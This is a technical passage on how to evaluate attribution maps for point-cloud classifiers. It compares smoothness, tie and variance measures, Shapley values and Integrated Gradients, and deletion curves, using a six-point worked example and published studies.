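Levi and Gilboa argue for smoothness with a thought experiment about a cone. If the tip is removed, the points beside it take over its role, so importance should fall off gradually with distance from the tip.

This requires the neighbour to be a good substitute, so there is more reason to expect smooth scores in a denser cloud. In the six-point example, removing the point at x = 0 loses the maximum of 1, and its neighbour can supply only 0.64 instead. With a point every 0.01, the neighbour would supply 0.98.

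The substitute also has to be nearby, and this can fail at any density. On a flat table top, for example, the substitute for a deleted point may be on the far side. A tester can measure how often this happens by deleting each critical point in turn and recording its distance to the point that then supplies the maximum. If most substitutes are within a few point spacings, a smooth map of potential contributions is justified for that network.

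Another argument is that people find coherent maps easier to read. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Point Clouds using Gradient-based Visualisations*, Tayyub, Sarmad and Schönborn showed people clouds containing two objects, with a map computed for the class of one of them. Guessing would identify the right object 50% of the time. People picked it 72% of the time with the paper's own part-level maps, 51% with plain gradients, and 44% with the grainier maps of Zheng and colleagues. The methods differ in more than smoothness, so the study doesn't show that smoothness caused the higher accuracy.

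### Why they sometimes should not

If a network depends on a sharp edge, a faithful map has to show one. In *Visualizing Point Cloud Classifiers by Curvature Smoothing*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) gradually flattened the curved parts of shapes and searched for the smallest change that would destroy a classifier's confidence. For one car, confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.09. When they smoothed as much of the car as they could without losing the prediction, confidence stayed at 0.99. This shows that a few edges can decide the result, but not that every edge matters, because they selected the areas by optimisation.

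A network may even depend on scattered single points. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) try to remove visual noise from gradient maps of images, but they concede that the noisy maps might be faithful and the scattered pixels central to the network's decision. They think it more likely that the gradient fluctuates meaninglessly with tiny changes to the input. To support this, they moved one image slightly towards a noisy copy that a person could not tell from the original. The gradient at a single pixel changed sharply along the way, although the network classified every version correctly.

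An attribution map can be smooth and still have sharp edges if its scores are even within each surface and change abruptly only where surfaces meet. Gupta and colleagues found something like this on PointNet++, where Integrated Gradients gave their clearest maps, with high scores at corners and edges and low scores on flat surfaces. Levi and Gilboa ask only for "some local smoothness", which allows such maps, but some measures of smoothness penalise them much more than others.

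### Four measures

All four measures use a neighbour graph, which joins each point to its k nearest points. This relation isn't always mutual, so the usual rule is to draw an edge between two points if either is among the other's k nearest. Let aᵢ be the score of point i, dᵢⱼ the distance between points i and j, and M the number of edges. The sums and the maximum run over the edges.

- **Largest slope:** max |aᵢ − aⱼ| / dᵢⱼ
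- **Mean absolute difference:** (1/M) · Σ |aᵢ − aⱼ|. Without the division by M, this is the total variation.
- **Mean squared difference:** (1/M) · Σ (aᵢ − aⱼ)². Without the division, this is the Dirichlet energy, which some authors also halve.
- **Moran's I:** (1/M) · Σ (aᵢ − ā)(aⱼ − ā), divided by the score variance, where ā is the mean score.

Moran's I measures spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring points to have scores on the same side of the mean. It is close to 1 for a very smooth map and negative if neighbours tend to fall on opposite sides. When the scores are randomly shuffled, its average is −1/(N − 1) for N points, which is −0.2 for six points and −0.01 for 101.

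In the six-point example, joining each point to the next on the line gives five edges. The table also shows results for 101 points on the same line.

| | Critical-point map, 6 points | Pre-pooling norm, 6 points | Critical-point map, 101 points | Pre-pooling norm, 101 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Largest slope | 5 | 1.6 | 100 | 1.98 |
| Mean absolute difference | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
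| Mean squared difference | 0.40 | 0.051 | 0.02 | 0.00013 |
| Moran's I | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.96 |

The norm does better on every row. As the sampling gets finer, the critical-point map's largest slope becomes 20 times worse, as the 1/h bound requires, but its mean differences become 20 times better because there are still only two jumps, now among 100 edges instead of five.

The norm's advantage in mean absolute difference comes only from its smaller range. When rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the norm has the same mean absolute difference as the critical-point map, 0.40 with six points and 0.02 with 101. Both maps fall from 1 to 0 and rise to 1 again. Total variation on a line is the total distance the scores fall and rise, whether in one jump or in fifty steps. Squaring the differences penalises the jump more than the small steps, so with 101 points the mean squared difference is 0.0005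 for the rescaled norm and 0.02 for the critical-point map.

The mean absolute difference is therefore the better choice for a map that should have sharp borders, such as one marking a cup's handle. The mean squared difference and the largest slope suit a map whose values should fall gradually, like Levi and Gilboa's cone.

### Neighbours, density and scale

The next table shows how the measures change for clouds sampled from a surface. In a gradual map, scores change little between neighbours. The last column is for a map that gives a fixed number of isolated points a score of 1 and all other points 0. Critical points come close to this pattern in very dense clouds because the number of features limits the number of critical points.

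| | All scores times 10 | Larger k, gradual map | Four times as many points, gradual map | Four times as many points, isolated 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest slope | × 10 | same or slightly higher | about the same | × 2 |
| Mean absolute difference | × 10 | higher | ÷ 2 | ÷ 4 |
| Mean squared difference | × 100 | higher | ÷ 4 | ÷ 4 |
| Moran's I | same | lower | closer to 1 | stays near 0 |

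Measured by mean absolute difference, the map with isolated 1s appears to get smoother faster than the gradual map as points are added. A tester who relies on this measure alone to compare clouds of different sizes could draw the wrong conclusion.

The effect of k is largest in small clouds. If the graph in the six-point example joins each point to its two nearest points, each end point gains an edge to the point two places away. These two extra edges lower the norm's Moran's I from 0.20 to −0.27. In a large cloud, the same k would hardly matter, but using 50 neighbours instead of 10 would. The simplest remedy is to join all points within a fixed distance, such as 0.15 in a cloud scaled to the unit sphere, so that "neighbouring" refers to the same distance at every density. Alternatively, k can grow in proportion to the number of points.

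The largest slope can be inflated by the few points that random sampling puts almost on top of each other. For 1,024 random points on a unit sphere, the closest two are typically about 0.0025 apart, while the average distance from a point to its nearest neighbour is about 0.055. A score difference of 0.01 between the closest two gives a slope of 4. The 95th percentile of the slopes is less sensitive to such close pairs, but it will miss a few genuine jumps, so both numbers belong in the results.

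To compare methods, the tester has to remove the scale of the scores. Dividing by the range is risky because one extreme score can make a rough map look smooth. If the scores alternate between 0 and 1 and a single point has a score of 100, the typical difference between neighbours falls from 1 to 0.01 after rescaling. Extreme values are common in gradients. Smilkov and colleagues found that their image maps could come out almost entirely black unless they capped the highest values at about the 99th percentile. Moran's I already divides by the variance. For the mean squared difference, the tester can divide by the average squared difference between *all* pairs of points. The result, called Geary's C, averages 1 for shuffled scores. In the six-point example it is 0.54 for the norm and 0.75 for the critical-point map. Replacing the scores with their ranks before calculating either statistic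 limits the influence of extreme values.

A smoothness test can also use either signed scores or their absolute values. Two neighbours with scores of 0.5 and −0.5 differ by 1, but their absolute values are equal. Smilkov and colleagues got clearer pictures from absolute values on photographs, but thought signed values could be informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. The test should keep the signs if the user will see them.

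### A smooth model or a smooth map

Shen, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Representation Quality of DNNs for 3D Point Cloud Processing*, measured smoothness numerically, though for regions instead of points. They divided each cloud of 1,024 points into 32 regions and calculated the Shapley value φ of each one. This is the change in the network's output when the region joins a selection of the others, averaged over all possible selections and weighted so that every selection size counts equally. The output v is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct class. They removed a region by moving its points to the centre of the cloud. Calculating the output for every selection would take too long, so they estimated the Shapley values from a random sample.

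Their measure is

non-smoothness = average of |φ(i) − φ(j)| / Z

over all clouds, all rotated or shifted versions of each cloud, all regions i, and all regions j near i. Z is the average size of the difference in v between the whole cloud and a cloud with every region at the centre. Lower values mean smoother attributions.

They tested five standard networks, including GCNN, a version of DGCNN that does not rebuild its neighbour graph at every layer. They also trained a second GCNN adversarially, on the rotations and shifts that raised its loss the most. They used ModelNet10, a smaller version of ModelNet40, and ten of the 16 categories in ShapeNet part. The ShapeNet columns below exclude the knife category.

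| | ModelNet10, rotated | ModelNet10, shifted | ShapeNet, rotated | ShapeNet, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 0.071 | 0.029 | 0.025 | 0.015 |
| PointNet++ | 0.091 | 0.041 | 0.034 | 0.017 |
| PointConv | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.081 | 0.039 |
| DGCNN | 0.071 | 0.031 | 0.044 | 0.021 |
| GCNN | 0.083 | 0.034 | 0.049 | 0.025 |
| GCNN, adversarially trained | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.022 | 0.023 |

Shapley values add up to the difference between the output for the whole cloud and the output with every region removed. The average region's share is therefore roughly 1/32 of Z, or 0.031. A non-smoothness of 0.083 is large, because it means that neighbouring regions differ by about 2.7 times this share.

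Shen and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes a network's attributions smoother. The table supports this for rotated shapes, where the GCNN's figure fell by more than half on both datasets. For shifted shapes, the reductions of 0.004 and 0.002 are much smaller than the reported standard deviations of about 0.01. The larger drop under rotation may be because the ordinary GCNN handles rotation badly, so many of its attributions in that test describe incorrect predictions. The adversarially trained network was also less accurate, at 91.0% on ModelNet10 compared with 95.1% for the ordinary one. The ranking of the standard networks isn't stable, since PointConv was the smoothest of the five on rotated ModelNet10 shapes and the roughest on ShapeNet.

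The normalisation can fail, as it did for knives. When the results include them, adversarial training seems to increase the GCNN's roughness on ShapeNet from 0.050 to 0.054 for rotation and from 0.027 to 0.056 for shifts. The adversarially trained network classified an empty cloud, with all points at the centre, as a knife, with almost the same probability as it gave a real knife. Z for knives must therefore have been close to zero, and dividing by it would inflate even small differences. Shen and colleagues retrained the network five times from different starting weights, and it classified the empty cloud as a knife every time.

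The number of regions also affects the score. A related measure is how much a region's attribution changes when the shape rotates. For PointNet, this was 0.086 with 64 regions, 0.159 with 32 and 0.292 with 16. Larger regions have larger shares of the total attribution, so the differences between shares are larger too. Multiplying by the number of regions gives 5.5, 5.1 and 4.7, which removes most of the effect. The same correction should help with non-smoothness, which also compares shares of a total.

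Shen and colleagues use one attribution method throughout and treat smoothness as a property of the *network*. They reason that benchmark objects are simple (a bed, for example, consists mainly of a few flat surfaces), so most neighbouring regions have similar structure and should have similar attributions. They exempt special regions such as edges from this expectation, but their formula still includes those regions in the average. Their results suggest that the exemption matters, because the regions most sensitive to rotation were usually at edges and corners and tended to have large attributions.

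Levi and Gilboa want the *map* to be smooth, while Shen and colleagues want it to reveal when a network treats two neighbouring regions very differently. These aims can conflict, because a method that smooths away a real difference would make a poor network look good. A comparison of networks should therefore keep the attribution method and the regions fixed. Changing the network can also make maps smoother without hiding anything. Smilkov and colleagues, for example, got cleaner gradient maps from image networks trained on noisy images.

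### Smoothness by construction

Some methods produce smooth maps whatever the network does. Tan and Kotthaus give every point in a LIME cluster the same score, so neighbouring points can differ in score only at cluster borders. With 20 clusters, each contains about 51 of the 1,024 points. If the points formed a square grid and the clusters were square blocks, only about 14% of the edges between adjacent points would cross a border. Giving the clusters random scores would then produce a Moran's I of about 0.86. With 128 clusters, it would be about 0.65. These values, rather than zero, are the baseline that a LIME map has to exceed. A tester can calculate the exact baseline for a given cloud by shuffling the scores among the clusters.

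Tan and Kotthaus acknowledge that clustering also hides differences. If half of a cluster raises the output by 0.6 and the other half lowers it by 0.5, the whole cluster may score 0.1 and look unimportant. They call this contribution neutralization, and smaller clusters reduce it. Their linear model also matched the network's output better with more clusters, but a close match means little with 1,024 clusters because 1,000 perturbed clouds are too few to determine that many weights.

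Mulawade, Garth and Wiebel (2025), in *XAI for Point Cloud Data Using Perturbations Based on Meaningful Segmentation*, show how much the clustering can affect which part of an object appears most important. On one chair, the most important part was the top when they used three k-means clusters, but the front left corner of the seat and the lower part of a front leg when they increased the number to 12. They replace the clusters with parts that a person would recognise, such as wings or wheels, which they find with a separate segmentation network for each of 16 object types. They score each part by moving all its points to a single point on the rest of the object and measuring the change in the classifier's output.

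These maps are even within each part, but the segmentation network sets the borders, and it is right only 65 to 80% of the time. If the classifier relies on the tip of a wing, the map will still colour the whole wing. The method can also give distant parts the same score. It treats a motorbike's two wheels as one part unless an extra clustering step separates them, and when Mulawade and colleagues separated them, the front wheel mattered more. A neighbour graph can't reveal this blurring because the two wheels aren't neighbours.

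Interpolation has a similar effect in networks that score only some of the points. A score filled in as a weighted average can't fall outside the range of the scores it averages. In the six-point example, suppose a method scores only the points at 0, 0.4 and 0.8, whose critical-point scores are 1, 0 and 0. Averaging gives 0.5 at 0.2 and 0 at 0.6, and the point at 1 copies the 0 of its nearest scored neighbour. The largest slope has halved to 2.5, but one of the two critical points has disappeared from the map.

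Tayyub and colleagues avoid interpolation for this kind of network. They score the points that survive to the last feature layer, move them to the centre, run the network again on what remains, and repeat until every point has a score. Every score then comes from the network, but each round uses a different cloud. Two neighbours scored in different rounds may get different scores because the shape had lost more points by the later round, which could add roughness unrelated to the original prediction.

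SmoothGrad averages over n noisy copies of the input instead of over points. With M(x) as the gradient map of input x, the result is

M̂(x) = (1/n) · Σ M(x + ε), where ε is Gaussian with standard deviation σ

Smilkov and colleagues judged by eye that a σ of 10 to 20% of the input's range worked well on images, and that going beyond 50 noisy copies made little visible difference. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the resulting attributions are slightly less precise locally than those of the plain gradient.

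Noise of 10% of the range works for images but is too high for a point cloud in a unit sphere, where it equals 0.2, almost twice the spacing of 1,024 evenly spread points. In the six-point example, a σ of 0.1 is only half the spacing, and the point at 0.2 overtakes the point at 0 in about 8% of the noisy copies. The average gradient sizes at 0, 0.2 and 0.4 are about 1.86, 0.15 and 0.00, compared with 2, 0 and 0 without noise. The map is hardly smoother, but it does show which point would take over.

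The result also depends on whether the lengths of the gradients are taken before or after averaging. *BayesGrad* (2018), which uses SmoothGrad on graph networks, takes the lengths first and then averages them. If a point's gradient is 2 in one noisy copy and −2 in the next, the average length is 2, while the length of the average gradient is 0.

### Checking for too much smoothing

A constant map gets a perfect score on three of the four measures. The fourth, Moran's I, is undefined because the map has zero variance, so the tester will at least notice the problem.

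Averaging each score with its neighbours' scores has a similar effect. Chen, Wu and colleagues describe the corresponding operation for coordinates, which moves each point part of the way towards the average of its neighbours and filters out fine detail. The table shows how the critical-point map in the six-point example changes when each point takes the average of its own score and its neighbours' scores.

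| | Original | Averaged once | Averaged twice | Pre-pooling norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest slope | 5 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Mean absolute difference | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Mean squared difference | 0.40 | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.051 |
| Moran's I | −0.10 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Score variance | 0.222 | 0.043 | 0.016 | 0.040 |

After one round, the critical-point map is about as smooth as the norm. With enough rounds, every point would score 0.25. Smoothness alone is therefore a weak reason to prefer the norm, since anyone can add it to another method with one line of code.

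In this model, averaging even improves the map, because the points next to a critical point would replace it if it were missing. Suppose instead that the network responds only to a small bump at x = 0.4, and the map is correctly 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Averaging once gives the points at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 the same score, although the points at 0.2 and 0.6 would not affect the output even if the point at 0.4 were missing.

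To tell the two cases apart, a tester can subtract the smoothed map from the original, which leaves a residual at each point. The tester then does the same for a second sample of the object, transfers both sets of residuals to the same locations and calculates their correlation. If the residuals are unrelated, the smoothing removed differences that depended on chance. A clear positive correlation means that the smoothing removed detail that reappears when the object is sampled again. Repeating the procedure on smooth random maps can show how much correlation to expect by chance. This is a suggestion, not an established test.

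For the critical-point map and the second sample at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the correlation between the residuals is 0.97. The averaging has blurred a repeatable pattern in which the ends matter more than the points beside them. On a flat table top, where the critical point lands in a different place in every sample, the correlation should be close to zero, and averaging would do little harm to a map of potential contributions. The tester can widen the smoothing gradually and stop when the residuals begin to correlate.

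LIME and segment maps have no unsmoothed version to subtract from. The tester can instead split each cluster or part in two and run the method again, using enough perturbed clouds to keep the noise low. If the same half scores clearly higher on repeated runs and on new samples, the original cluster was too large.

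## Telling low-scoring points apart

A smooth map can still give most of an object the same low score, in which case it can't show which of those points would matter most if the top-scoring ones were missing. In the six-point example, suppose a filter deletes the points at 0 and 1, and only two of the remaining four can stay. Ranking by pre-pooling norm keeps 0.2 and 0.8, which give an output of 1.28. The critical-point map gives all four the same score, so the pair has to be chosen at random, which gives an output of 0.93 on average.

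Low scores can also help explain a mistake. Li and colleagues took a bench that a network had classified as a sofa and sorted its points into four levels by score. The points in the top level formed the outline of a sofa, and those in the bottom level formed the seat, which benches and sofas have in common. This is only one object, but a map with zeros below the top level couldn't have separated the seat from the points in the two middle levels.

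### Zeros, ties and spread

The simplest diagnostics are the share of points that score exactly zero, and the number and size of the groups of tied points. A group of t tied points can be ranked in t! ways, so the map leaves that many orders open. Entropy puts the same information on a scale that works for large clouds:

H = −Σ pₖ · log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of points with the k-th distinct score. H is 0 if all points are tied, and log₂ N if all N scores differ.

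The table shows these measures for the four middle points of the six-point example. The last column is for a critical-point map with random noise added. The noisy map's scores at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 are 0.12, −0.08, 0.08 and −0.12 in one run, and 0.08, 0.12, −0.12 and −0.08 in the next.

| | Critical-point map | Pre-pooling norm | Critical-point map plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact zeros | 4 | 0 | 0 |
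| Ties | one group of four | two pairs | none |
| Possible orders | 24 | 4 | 1 |
| Entropy (bits) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Score variance | 0 | 0.0064 | 0.0104 |
| Covariance between two runs | 0 | 0.0064 | 0 |

The noisy map does best on the first five rows, even though the noise adds no information. Only comparing two runs reveals the noise.

In a large cloud, the share of tied pairs is easier to interpret than the number of orders. In Chen and colleagues' PointNet, an average of 688 of the 1,024 points had a gradient of zero. Pairs of these points make up 45% of all pairs in the cloud and all pairs in the bottom half. A comparison of methods should use the same low-scoring group throughout, such as the non-critical points, because the bottom half contains different points for each method.

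Raw variance also depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing the variance of the low group by that of the whole map removes the scale, and gives 0.0064/0.040 = 0.16 for the norm, but one extreme score at the top can push this ratio close to zero even if the low scores don't change. Converting the scores to ranks doesn't help, because the ranks of N untied points always have the same variance. Entropy doesn't depend on scale, but scores that differ only in the ninth decimal place count as distinct, so the tester should first round them to about the size of the noise.

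Some ties are correct. The norm ties 0.2 with 0.8 because the example is symmetric about its midpoint, and no good map should separate them. Levi and Gilboa expect symmetric scores for a bottle or a cone too. They found that maps from a DGCNN trained with labels emphasised the front of these shapes, while maps from the same architecture trained without labels were nearly symmetric. They suspect a bias in the dataset, such as cups whose handles mostly face forward. Scores around the bottle varied more for the network trained with labels, but this may come from a fault in the network and does not reflect a better attribution method. A tester who wants fewer ties should first check whether the tied points are mirror images.

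### Separating signal from noise

Suppose each score is the sum of a fixed value for that point and independent noise that changes from run to run. The covariance between two runs, calculated over the low-scoring points, then estimates the variance of the fixed values. Call this S. As in the resampling test, half the mean squared difference between the runs estimates the noise variance, E. If the tester averages R runs, the share of the variance that is signal is

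S / (S + E/R)

If we take the norm's variance (0.0064) as the signal and the variance in the table (0.0104) as the noise, signal makes up 38% of the total variance in a single run and 75% in an average of five runs.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, compared LIME with two ways of estimating Shapley values. For each number of model evaluations, they estimated the score of one input 200 times and plotted the 10th and 90th percentiles. The same plot for a few low-scoring points would show how many evaluations a tester needs before the points' score ranges stop overlapping.

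The tester has to measure agreement between runs within the low-scoring group. If the top third of a map keeps its exact order between runs and the other two thirds are shuffled at random, the rank correlation over the whole map is still about 0.70. The tester should also use one run to choose the low group and two other runs to measure agreement, since a point can land in the group because its noise happened to be low in the first run.

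Ties can produce false agreement between runs. Many programs rank tied points by their place in the file, so two runs on the same file will put 688 points that all score zero in the same order. Shuffling the points between runs prevents this.

*Introspection in Learned Semantic Scene Graph Localisation* (2025) uses several attribution methods to rank object types by their importance to a network that recognises places from the objects in them. Gradient and Shapley rankings varied more between runs than those from Integrated Gradients, but their highest and lowest ranks usually matched the consensus of all the methods. The lowest ranks may therefore be more reliable than the middle ones. But the study ranked only a handful of object types, whereas a point cloud has hundreds of points with similarly low scores, and the surroundings also varied between runs.

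With a deterministic method, the tester has to compare two samples of the object instead of two runs, and calculate the covariance after transferring both maps to the same locations. For a method that trains its own explainer network, the tester should also repeat the training.

Even a repeatable ranking of low-scoring points may not answer the user's question. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) point out in *Null importance* that a conclusion about importance can be stable but consistently based on the wrong kind of relevance.

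### How InfoCons uses score variance

Li and colleagues use score variance to choose the settings of their method, InfoCons. It trains a small network to find out how much of each point's features a classifier can do without:

1. The classifier, already trained, computes features z for each point at a chosen layer.
2. The small network reads these features and produces a mask m, with a value between 0 and 1 for every feature of every point.
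3. InfoCons mixes the features with random noise ε that has the same mean and variance as the features: ẑ = m · z + (1 − m) · ε. A mask value of 1 keeps a feature, and 0 replaces it with noise.
4. The rest of the classifier makes its prediction from ẑ. Training minimises the classification error plus β times a penalty for information that survives the mask.

A point's score is the average of its mask values. The noise matters because a point's features often contain information about its neighbours. An earlier version shrank the features without replacing them with noise, and it highlighted nearly every point in networks that group neighbouring points.

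The weight β sets how strongly the method compresses. If β is close to zero, the small network should mask very little, and most scores should be high. If β is very large, the network should mask nearly everything, and accuracy will fall. The scores are almost constant in both cases. Li and colleagues therefore look for a β that gives high score variance and relatively high test accuracy, and report that one exists for DGCNN on ModelNet40.

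This use of variance avoids part of the scale problem, since every score lies between 0 and 1. But it measures the spread of the whole map, so it doesn't show whether the low scores differ from one another. Variance is highest, at 0.25, when half the points score 1 and half score 0, which leaves the points within each half tied. Scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 rank every point but have a variance of only about 0.083. If accuracy were equal, choosing β by variance alone would favour the two-level map. Variance within the low group is a better measure for a tester who wants a ranking of unimportant points.

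Li and colleagues also judge the choice of layer by variance. They recommend the deepest layer that still has more than 256 points, because deeper features describe the shape better but mix more neighbours together. They couldn't follow this rule for PCT, MaskPoint and PointMLP, three of their eight networks. PCT has 256 points at every layer they list, MaskPoint has 64, and PointMLP has at most 256, though they used a PointMLP layer with 64. In the examples they show for PCT, changing β or the size of the small network did not produce a recognisable part.

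When a layer has fewer points than the input, InfoCons fills in each missing score with a weighted average of the scores of the three nearest scored points. This removes ties without adding information. A cloud of 1,024 points can have almost 1,024 distinct scores even though the network produced only 64. Zeros and ties should therefore be counted before interpolation.

### When an input should score zero

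Some of the best-known attribution theory requires certain inputs to score exactly zero. Shapley values, which Shen and colleagues used to score regions of a cloud, come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. *The Explanation Game* (2019) lists their axioms, including the dummy axiom, under which a player who adds nothing to *any* selection of the other players must get zero.

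In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced Integrated Gradients and an axiom called Sensitivity(b). The axiom requires an input to get zero attribution if the function doesn't mathematically depend on that input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls this the version of the dummy axiom for differentiable models.

Non-critical points aren't dummies, so these axioms don't support the zeros that the critical-point map gives them. In the six-point example, adding the point at 0.2 to a selection that contains only the points at 0.4 and 0.6 raises the output from 0.72 to 1.00. It adds nothing only when the selection already contains the point at 0.

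Lundberg and Lee tested how people divide credit in such cases. Three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and the group won $5 because only the best score counted. Shapley values split the first $4 equally between the first two men, since either could have provided it. The first man also gets the last dollar, which only he could provide, for a total of $3. The third man gets nothing. Among 52 people who were asked to divide the money, the most common answer agreed much better with Shapley values than with the other methods tested. On this view, the runner-up deserves credit even though removing him would not change the payoff.

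The same calculation works for max-pooling, with points as players and one game per feature. If an empty selection gives an output of 0, the Shapley values for the six points are 0.60 for the points at 0 and 1, 0.25 for those at 0.2 and 0.8, and 0.14 for those at 0.4 and 0.6. The dummy axiom holds, no point scores zero, and the points rank in the same order as under the norm. Lundberg and Lee give an algorithm that computes the Shapley values of a maximum over M inputs in a number of steps proportional to M² instead of M · 2^M. A real network also has a classifier after pooling, so they approximate the values for the whole network by passing them back one layer at a time.

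Integrated Gradients meets its own version of the axiom but still gives some runners-up a score of zero. For max(x₁, x₂) with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0 for both, x₂ is larger all along the path, so it gets 3 and x₁ gets 0. The Shapley values are 2.5 for x₂ and 0.5 for x₁. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar disagreement between the two methods for min(x₁, x₂) and consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result. Their axiom requires irrelevant inputs to score zero but allows some relevant inputs to score zero too.

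A small gradient is even weaker evidence that a point is irrelevant. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though changing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

Raskutti and colleagues separate three claims that a zero might make about an input:

- **Global:** the function doesn't depend on the input anywhere.
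- **Local:** the function doesn't depend on it within some neighbourhood of the current values.
- **Pointwise:** the gradient with respect to it is zero at the current values.

For smooth functions, a global zero implies a local one, and a local zero implies a pointwise one, but neither implication holds in reverse. The point at 0.2 is a local zero because small movements don't affect the output, but it isn't a global zero because moving it to 1.5 raises the output to 3.25. A pointwise zero can even be critical. If the model has a third feature, 4x(1 − x), a point at exactly 0.5 supplies its maximum, where the feature's slope is zero.

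A test of whether a map's zeros are correct therefore depends on which claim it checks. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2020) replaces one input at a time with random values while keeping the others fixed. It counts the inputs that the map scores as zero although the output depends on them, plus the inputs that the map scores as nonzero although the output doesn't. Lower counts are better. If the replacements in the six-point example lie between 0 and 1, the four middle points never affect the output, so the critical-point map gets 0 and the norm gets 4. If they lie between −0.5 and 1.5, every point can affect the output, so the critical-point map gets 4 and the norm gets 0. The range of replacements therefore has to be reported with the count.

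Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez also prefer short explanations, and measure complexity by counting non-zero scores. The critical-point map has two and the norm has six. This measure conflicts with the wish for variance among unimportant points. Their other measure, effective complexity, avoids the conflict. It is the smallest number of top-scoring inputs that keeps the expected error below a chosen limit when all the others vary. With replacements between 0 and 1, it is two for both maps, so the norm is not penalized for also ranking the other points.

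### Redundant points and minimal sets

Deleting points one at a time fails to tell them apart when every point has a close substitute. If each of the six points appears twice, deleting any single point leaves the output at 2, so all twelve deletion scores are zero, even though deleting both copies of the point at 0 lowers the output by 0.36. Shapley values still rank the points in the same order, because each copy gets half of the original point's value.

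Methods that look for a minimal sufficient set deal with redundancy by choosing one set of points and dropping their substitutes. Xing and Lagniez divide each ModelNet40 cloud into 16 regions and allow their method, MiSS, to select at most six, so at least ten score zero. On PointNet, the prediction stayed the same in about 90% of trials in which MiSS kept the selected regions and replaced the others with random patches. A zero means only that the selected regions were enough without that region, and Xing and Lagniez don't claim that the unselected regions are irrelevant.

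More than one subset of points may be enough to preserve a prediction. Suppose the six-point model keeps its prediction as long as the output is at least 1.2, and the unselected points are deleted. No single point is sufficient, but six pairs are: (0, 1), (0, 0.8), (0, 0.6), (1, 0.2), (1, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8). Each pair is a valid minimal set, even (0.2, 0.8), which gives both critical points a score of zero. Across the six pairs, the points at 0 and 1 appear three times each, those at 0.2 and 0.8 twice, and those at 0.4 and 0.6 once. These counts recover the norm's ranking, which is lost when only one minimal set is used.

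MiSS doesn't collect them all, because once it has found a sufficient set, it searches only for smaller ones. During the search, it learns a graded weight for each region from how often the selections it tested preserved the prediction, but it uses these weights only to choose what to test next. Publishing them alongside the selected set would give users a provisional ranking of the other regions, which a tester could check with repeated runs.

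The maps measure different things, even where they agree on the ends of the segment. The Integrated Gradients baseline in this table has all six points at 0.5.

| Map | Question it answers | 0 and 1 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | How fast does the output change if this point moves slightly? | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Single deletion | How much does the output fall if only this point is missing? | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
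| Integrated Gradients | How much of the change from the baseline came through this point? | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimal set (0 and 1 selected) | Is this point in a small group that is enough for the prediction? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | How much does this point add, on average, to selections of the others? | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Pre-pooling norm | How strongly does the network respond to this point before pooling? | 1 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

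The zeros in the first four rows are correct for what those methods measure, so the low variance there isn't a fault in the methods. It becomes a problem when someone uses such a map to choose which of the remaining points to keep. Of the last two rows, the Shapley value is better justified because it measures effects on the output. The norm takes much less computation, and it matches the Shapley value's order here partly because the example weights both features equally.

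## Removing points in order of their score

The pre-pooling norm and the Shapley value rank the points of the six-point example in the same order, but on a trained network two maps will often disagree. The usual way to decide which to trust is to delete points in order of their score and measure the network's accuracy. If the scores reflect what the network depends on, accuracy should fall quickly when the highest-scoring points are removed first and hardly at all when the lowest-scoring ones are. However, a cloud with parts missing is unlike the clouds the network was trained on, so the network may fail for reasons that have little to do with how important the missing points were.

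### Calculating the curve

1. Score every point in every test cloud.
2. Delete the highest-scoring share r of each cloud, run the network on the rest, and record the accuracy A(r). Do this for a series of shares, such as 0, 5%, 10% and so on.
3. Calculate the area under the resulting curve by joining neighbouring measurements with straight lines:

   area = Σ (A(rₖ) + A(rₖ₊₁))/2 · (rₖ₊₁ − rₖ)

4. Repeat with the lowest scores first, and again with the points in random order.

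A good attribution map gives a small area when the highest-scoring points are removed first and a large area when the lowest-scoring points are removed first. The six-point example uses the model's output instead of accuracy and removes two points at each step. Its areas only cover up to four deleted points because the model has no output for an empty cloud.

| Order of deletion | All six points | Two deleted | Four deleted | Area |
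|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-pooling norm, highest first | 2 | 1.28 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Critical points, highest first (average) | 2 | 1.28 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Random order (average) | 2 | 1.72 | 1.20 | 1.11 |
| Either map, lowest first | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 |

Both maps rank the points at 0 and 1 first, and removing them lowers the output to 1.28. The norm ranks 0.2 and 0.8 next, and removing those lowers the output to 0.72. The critical-point map gives four points the same score at this stage, so the next two are chosen at random. If they are 0.4 and 0.6, the output stays at 1.28.

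Deleting the lowest-scored points first can't distinguish the two maps, because with max-pooling, removing the four middle points in any order leaves the output unchanged. The output of a PointNet without alignment networks should also stay the same until the first critical point is removed. If a map ranks every critical point above the rest, that happens after 60 to 70% of the cloud is gone. For this kind of network, the order of the unimportant points therefore mainly affects the later part of the *high-first* curve.

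### Choices that change the result

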